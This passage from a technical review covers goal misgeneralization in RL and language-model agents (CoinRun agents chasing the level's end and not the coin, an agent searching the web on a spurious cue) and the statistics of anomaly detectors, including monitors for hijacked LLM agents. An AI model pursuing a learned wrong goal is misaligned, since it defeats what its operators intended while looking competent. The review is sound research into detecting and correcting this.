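A larger study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), supports using the raw observations to decide when to ask for help. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments. Helpers trained on the test conditions did better in 15 of the environments when their input included the raw observations. Among methods not trained on the test conditions, none was the best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Methods based on logits beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. The study is weaker evidence about wrong goals, because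 its version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels and not the position of the coin. An agent with the wrong goal may not be uncertain, even though an agent that finds a level too hard may well be.

### Remedies

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking a person one question. Their agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. From this it produced two possible reward functions, which turned out to correspond to "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the right function. The agent then trained on the new levels, using that function as its reward.

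| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.7% |

ACE without the human answer maximises the average of the two rewards. That is sensible in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then continue to the right, but it would work badly if one goal ruled out the other. The method resembles DivDis, described earlier, which also needs unlabelled examples of the new situation. ACE is proprietary, and the test covers one game. The best version still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a figure for an agent trained on the true reward there, it is hard to tell how many of those levels were just difficult.

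Abdel Sadek and colleagues change the training objective instead. Standard training maximises the average reward, so it puts little weight on rare levels. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may never correct. Minimax-regret training looks at the worst case. The regret in a level is

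regret = best possible reward − reward the agent gets,

and an adversary keeps choosing levels where the regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. For standard training, they prove that the wrong goal can survive if distinguishing levels are rare enough.

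In these experiments, standard training learned the right goal in two of three environments when about 10% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the third, "cheese on a dish", about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, the figure was 2%, so there is no general rule for how much variety is sufficient. The strongest regret-based method learned the right goal at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available. With a practical estimate, the same method did worse than standard training in "keys and chests", the most complex environment.

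When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had nothing to select, the same obstacle GroupDRO faced on Waterbirds. The adversary could still succeed if it was allowed to edit levels in ways that moved the cheese away from its usual place. Minimax-regret training also needs a reliable reward in the new levels, so someone must already have decided that the cheese is the goal.

A third approach is to make the agent's policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains decision trees to act as policies and includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. A tree makes each decision through a series of simple tests on named features. If no test in a CoinRun tree involved the coin, a reader could see the problem before deployment. The tree would also show which cue the agent follows, which an anomaly score can't show. But this approach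 requires named features and a tree small enough to read, and an agent that learns from game images has neither.

### Language-model agents

A recent experiment on language models closely resembles the A and B example. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looks like a reference to a web index, to every factual question. Half of the training questions therefore had the cue and the other half were mathematics, so the two never appeared together. They then added the cue to new mathematics questions and measured how often the agent searched the web.

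| Mathematics questions | Searches without the cue | Searches with the cue | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so a test of the final answers alone would have missed the problem. This failure is milder than ignoring the coin because the agent still tries to answer the question, though it has learned a wrong reason for using a tool.

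The effect was much weaker, at most 3.5 points, when the cue on the factual questions suggested code instead of search. Cues on the mathematics questions had little effect on tool use, apparently because the agent made almost no progress on mathematics during training. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. This fits the idea that goal misgeneralization requires competence, although they tested few conditions. As a remedy, they had another language model judge each tool call and deducted reward for unnecessary ones. This nearly eliminated the extra searches without lowering accuracy. The judge could identify unnecessary calls because its instructions defined when a tool is necessary, which the original reward did not specify.

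Robots controlled by language and vision models can make a similar mistake. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes policies that perform the task associated with a camera view in training instead of the task in the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, such as different coin positions in CoinRun.

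Language-model agents also tend to show useful uncertainty late. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence after every step. At the end of a task, this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tracked, including confidence, exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a line they later dropped. The CoinRun agent's requests at the far wall also came late, but that agent had the wrong goal from the start, whereas an agent halfway through a search may not yet have made its mistake. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which works for a research question but not for an action that can't be undone.

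Other monitoring methods have similar gaps. Process reward models score each intermediate step of an agent's reasoning, but according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), existing evidence doesn't show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent continually estimate its own chance of success and hand over to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The method depends on that estimate being calibrated, and most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. The method also seems poorly suited to goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has learned "go right" could accurately estimate its chance of reaching the wall and never ask for help, even when it misses the coin.

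An agent can also ask a question without giving up control. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes coding agents that request clarification when their instructions are ambiguous. The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the decision, and it may not be about what the agent is least sure of. In CoinRun, the best question is whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, but the agent can ask this only if it has both as candidate goals, as ACE did. The survey also notes that handing over a task helps most before the agent has committed to a course of action, so a request when the coin first appears is more useful than one at the wall.

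## Setting the alarm and deciding what follows it

A detector that ranks inputs well can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose each input has 50 features, the detector checks all 1,225 pairs, and each check wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If the checks were independent, 71% of ordinary inputs (1 − 0.999¹²²⁵) would set off at least one alarm. In practice, many pairs share a feature, so false alarms tend to fall on the same inputs. This lowers the 71%, but the average is still 1.2 false alarms per ordinary input.

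### The cost of correcting for many checks

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. To flag at most 1% of ordinary inputs, each of the 1,225 checks may flag only 0.0008% of them. A stricter threshold also means missing more unfamiliar pairs. The table's figures hold if scores for ordinary pairs follow a bell curve and an unfamiliar pair scores four standard deviations higher on average.

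| Checks | False-alarm rate per pair | Unfamiliar pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,225 pairs, uncorrected | 0.1% | 82% |
| All 1,225 pairs, corrected | 0.0008% | 38% |
| 49 pairs, corrected | 0.02% | 68% of those watched, none of the others |

The 49 pairs are those that include one chosen feature, such as the one that earns an agent its reward. Checking only these pairs finds more harmful pairs than the corrected check on all pairs if over 56% of the harmful pairs include that feature.

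A rate of 0.0008% is also hard to calibrate, since estimating it separately for each pair takes over 120,000 ordinary inputs. It is easier to score each input by its most unusual pair and calibrate that one score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works for any score. It compares a new input x with n ordinary inputs held out from training:

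p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs at least as unusual as x) / (n + 1).

An ordinary input gets a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time, no matter how the pairs are related. This guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that protect against this but detect somewhat fewer unfamiliar combinations.

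Another option is to add up the evidence from all the checks. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) combined 14 OOD detectors with Fisher's method, which sums −2 log p. The average AUROC was 0.898, compared with 0.885 using only the smallest p-value and 0.884 for the best single detector. Summing is less promising for checks on pairs of features, because a single odd pair can barely change the sum. If 1,224 of 1,225 independent checks are ordinary and the last has a p-value of one in a million, the total rises by only 0.4 standard deviations.

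### When harmful inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 inputs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so it is right in 1.8% of its alarms. This share is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are harmful,

precision = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

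The next table shows what happens with a stricter threshold, if harmful and other inputs both have bell-shaped scores of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

The detector's AUROC is about 0.98 in every row. Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false-alarm rates of around 1%.

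Precision also depends on which harmless inputs the detector receives. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an agent. With 2% of sessions attacked, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. Its precision was 11.7% if all the other sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks. Harmless new combinations are likely to lower the precision of a detector of unfamiliar combinations in the same way, so precision measured on a test set without them will be too high.

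The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest and flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. With α = 0.1, on average at most 10% of the flagged inputs are ordinary. But "ordinary" means drawn from the same distribution as the held-out data, so flagging a harmless input from a new source doesn't count as a false alarm.

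The procedure can also miss nearly all anomalies. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 held-out inputs and batches of 1,000 in which 5% were anomalies. One found 49.5% of the anomalies and the other 0.02%, because only the first gave many anomalies extremely small p-values. With too few held-out inputs, even a perfect detector can miss most anomalies. If there are 1,000, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. In a batch with five anomalies, a perfect detector therefore finds only 3% of them on average, and finding all five takes 1,999 held-out inputs. By the same reasoning, if 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, the procedure needs about 10,000 held-out inputs.

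How many false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends accepting more false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a missed attack is worse. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) cautions that people learn to ignore frequent warnings, even correct ones. Accepting more false alarms therefore makes sense only if the analysts have time to review them. One way to set the threshold is to start from the number of alarms they can handle, an approach that *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) develops mathematically. A team that can review 1,000 alarms per 100,000 inputs would choose roughly the 1% row of the table and catch 73 of the 100 harmful inputs.

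### How often harmless new combinations arrive

New combinations keep arriving even when nothing about the source of the data has changed, because no training set contains every rare one. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, predicts how often. The chance that the next input shows a combination never seen before is roughly

(number of combinations seen exactly once) / (number of inputs).

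Suppose ten photographs show four ducks on lakes, three gulls at sea, one duck at sea, one gull on a lake and one finch in a forest. Three pairings occur once, so the estimated rate of new pairings is 30%. Leaving out each photograph in turn shows why this works, since three of the ten have a pairing that doesn't appear in the other nine. Two of those three, the duck at sea and the gull on a lake, are unfamiliar combinations, because the other photographs still show each bird and each setting. The third has new values, because no other photograph shows a finch or a forest. The estimated rate of new pairings of known values is therefore about 20%.

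An input with more than two features contains several pairs. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same formula then estimates the expected number of new pairs per input, which can be greater than one. The paper's model assumes that the counted items occur independently, which overlapping pairs don't, but this affects the estimate's margin of error and not its average. The share of inputs that would raise an alarm can be estimated by the share of training inputs that contain at least one pair found in no other input.

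The share of ordinary records that contain new pairings sets an upper limit on the detector's precision. If 40 of the 10,000 shipping records in the earlier example contain a pairing of port and commodity that no other record has, about 0.4% of ordinary new records will contain a new pairing. A detector that flags exactly the records with new pairings will then raise about 400 false alarms per 100,000 ordinary records. If another 100 records are harmful and also have new pairings, only about 20% of its alarms will be correct.

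*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 records, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, although the error is usually much smaller when few combinations occur only once. Repeated data are a more serious problem. If every bird appears in 20 frames of the same video, no combination occurs only once and the estimate is zero. Combinations should then be counted once per bird or video, not once per frame. A simple check is to compute the estimate from the first half of the data and compare it with the rate of new combinations in the second half.

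### Judging one input and judging a stream

An alarm can warn that the model's answer to one input may be untrustworthy, or that recent inputs in a stream differ as a group from the training data. A stream alarm can use evidence too weak to judge any single input. With Dadalto and colleagues' combined score, eight images per group were enough to perfectly distinguish groups containing only new classes from ordinary groups. Groups in which only some images are from new classes require more images. A stream alarm also comes too late for the first inputs and doesn't identify which inputs were unusual.

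The simplest way to check a stream for unfamiliar combinations is to compare the rate of new combinations with the Good–Turing estimate. If the estimate is 40 new combinations in the next 10,000 shipping records, 50 could easily be chance, but 100 would be strong evidence that something has changed.

A more general method is a two-sample test, which compares a recent sample with a reference sample and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an influential early comparison of such tests on images. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, removed examples of one class and made adversarial changes (small edits designed to fool a classifier). They tried to detect each change from samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Some tests used raw pixels, while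 others used compressed versions of the images or a classifier's outputs.

The best method tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the detection rate at 1,000 images was 54%. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing one dimension at a time did about as well as joint tests.

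That result doesn't apply when only the pairing changes, as in the earlier A and B example. Noise and rotation change the distributions of single pixels, which separate tests can detect. A test on a classifier's outputs can detect a change in pairing only if the classifier responds differently to the new pairs.

Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the *Failing Loudly* tests, with average differences of 0.03 to 0.05 in detection accuracy. They also used data closer to this case, five families of artificial data streams in which each feature kept its distribution but the relation between features and label changed. Tests on one feature at a time detected nothing in four of the families and succeeded in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data were generated. The joint tests, including maximum mean discrepancy, detected the change in all five. These tests needed labels as part of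 their input, and the changes were in how features pair with the label, not with each other. But tests on one feature at a time miss both kinds of change for the same reason, which is that each feature's own distribution stays the same.

Another joint test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on held-out examples, the two samples differ. The classifier must be able to use interactions between features. In the A and B example, a logistic regression on A and B does no better than chance, because neither feature is informative alone. A decision tree can reach 75% accuracy by labeling an input new whenever A and B differ. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) builds a test from many decision trees and includes cases where only the dependence between features changes.

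Repeating a test adds false alarms, just as checking many pairs does. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises 1.2 false alarms a day on average. Pooling p-values from a large batch can push the rate above its nominal level, because the p-values all depend on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues calculate that Fisher's method with a nominal rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times the size of that set. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead uses a test designed to be repeated, which checks whether the model's average error has risen too far, not whether the data have changed.

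### Finding out whether the change does harm

That distinction matters because many real changes are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, where the handwritten sixes slant differently, but the difference did not harm the classifier. To judge harm, they used a second classifier to pick out the inputs that looked least like the old data, then compared the model's answers on these with the true labels. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every input. The same idea works for a single unfamiliar combination. If the model answers 50 typical examples of it correctly, its error rate on that combination is probably below 6%.

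Later methods try to judge harm without labels for the new data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, draw many slightly different versions of a network's last layer and raise an alarm if one disagrees with the original unusually often. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, retrain part of a model to contradict its own answers on new data while still getting labelled familiar examples right. They raise an alarm if this is unusually easy. Across 14 datasets, including Waterbirds, their method matched or beat existing ones on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. For the main comparison, they used data with known shifts to choose one setting. A user wouldn't have such data, so their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover those results.

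Both methods assume that the model is easier to contradict on inputs it gets wrong. But a network can classify a waterbird on land as a landbird with high confidence. If its features mostly represent the background, changing only the last layer may not produce a version that predicts otherwise, so these methods are a poor substitute for labelling a few examples.

### Choosing a response

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that several recent monitors for harmful shifts come with no guidance on what to do after an alarm. Checking the data is worthwhile before choosing a response. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish real changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data. For example, if a fault matches rows from two tables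 incorrectly, it can produce thousands of unfamiliar combinations of normal values, and the right response is to repair the table.

If the data are correct, the model can abstain, or give no answer. This is easy to build, but its value depends on how often the model would have been wrong. In the Waterbirds experiment that left waterbirds on land out of training, ordinary training got 38% of the worst group right and compositional risk minimization got 84%. For every 100 images in that group, abstaining would prevent 62 errors and lose 38 correct answers with ordinary training, but prevent only 16 errors and lose 84 correct answers with compositional risk minimization. Abstaining can also be unfair when the inputs are people, since those with unusual combinations of attributes would be refused most often. For an agent in the middle of a task, stopping may be as harmful as a wrong action.

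Having a person review each alarm preserves correct answers but takes time. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing the 5,085 alarms in the base-rate example takes 170 hours and finds 90 harmful inputs. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, this is worthwhile only if catching one harmful input is worth more than 56 reviews. The CoinRun experiments support asking for help, but not using a detector to decide when to ask, because asking at random worked about as well as using the best detector. People are most useful when they can answer a question that applies to many cases, such as whether the coin is the goal.

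A third option is to fall back to a simpler rule, such as sending every container with an odd pairing to routine inspection. This rule responds immediately and needs no reviewer for each alarm. It has the least evidence of the options, since none of the studies covered here compares a fallback rule with the original model on unfamiliar combinations. A replacement can also be worse than the original. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN designed for changing data, and it did measurably worse than the ordinary version on three of the 14 datasets, including Waterbirds. A fallback should at least not depend on the same misleading cue, and someone should test it on the combinations that trigger it.

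Collecting and labelling examples of the missing combination is the best-supported response. On Waterbirds, including the 56 images of waterbirds on land raised accuracy on the worst group by at least 20 points, both with ordinary training and with GroupDRO. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels brought a large improvement. But fine-tuning a digit classifier only on images of the missing combinations didn't improve its accuracy on rotated digits, so adding the new examples to the old data is safer than training on them alone.

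Saving flagged inputs for labelling is too slow to help with the input that raised the alarm, but it can work well even with an imprecise detector. Finding 56 harmful inputs takes about 56,000 reviews without a detector and about 3,200 with a detector whose alarms are right 1.8% of the time. That detector would be far too imprecise to justify interrupting a user at every alarm. A reasonable default is therefore to save flagged inputs for labelling, and to abstain or ask a person only when a wrong answer would be hard or impossible to undo.

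### What to report about a detector

Published tests often leave out what a user would need to predict the number of false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. Where a test set mixed attacks or anomalies with ordinary examples, they made up 16% to 86% of it, and no study varied that share. A report on a detector of unfamiliar combinations should include:

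- the list of features, how continuous values were sorted into bins, the interaction order, and how many training examples a combination needs to count as familiar
- the results of a held-out-cell test with its controls, next to those of a check on one feature at a time and a simple count of recorded combinations
- the threshold, how many held-out inputs it is based on, and confirmation that nobody used the test data to choose it
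- the false-alarm rate, given separately for familiar inputs and harmless new combinations
- the share of harmful combinations caught, for each combination and not only on average
- precision and the number of alarms per 1,000 inputs, for several plausible rates of harm, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000
- the Good–Turing estimate of how often new combinations will arrive, and the rate observed in later data
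- the model's error rate on flagged and unflagged inputs, since a new combination may be one it handles well
- for streams, the size of each sample, how often the test runs, how long it takes to notice a change and how many false alarms it raises per month
- what happens after an alarm, what it costs, and how many errors remain afterwards

All the rates need margins of error. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, if 1 session in 1,000 were attacked, as few as 15% of its alarms might be correct.
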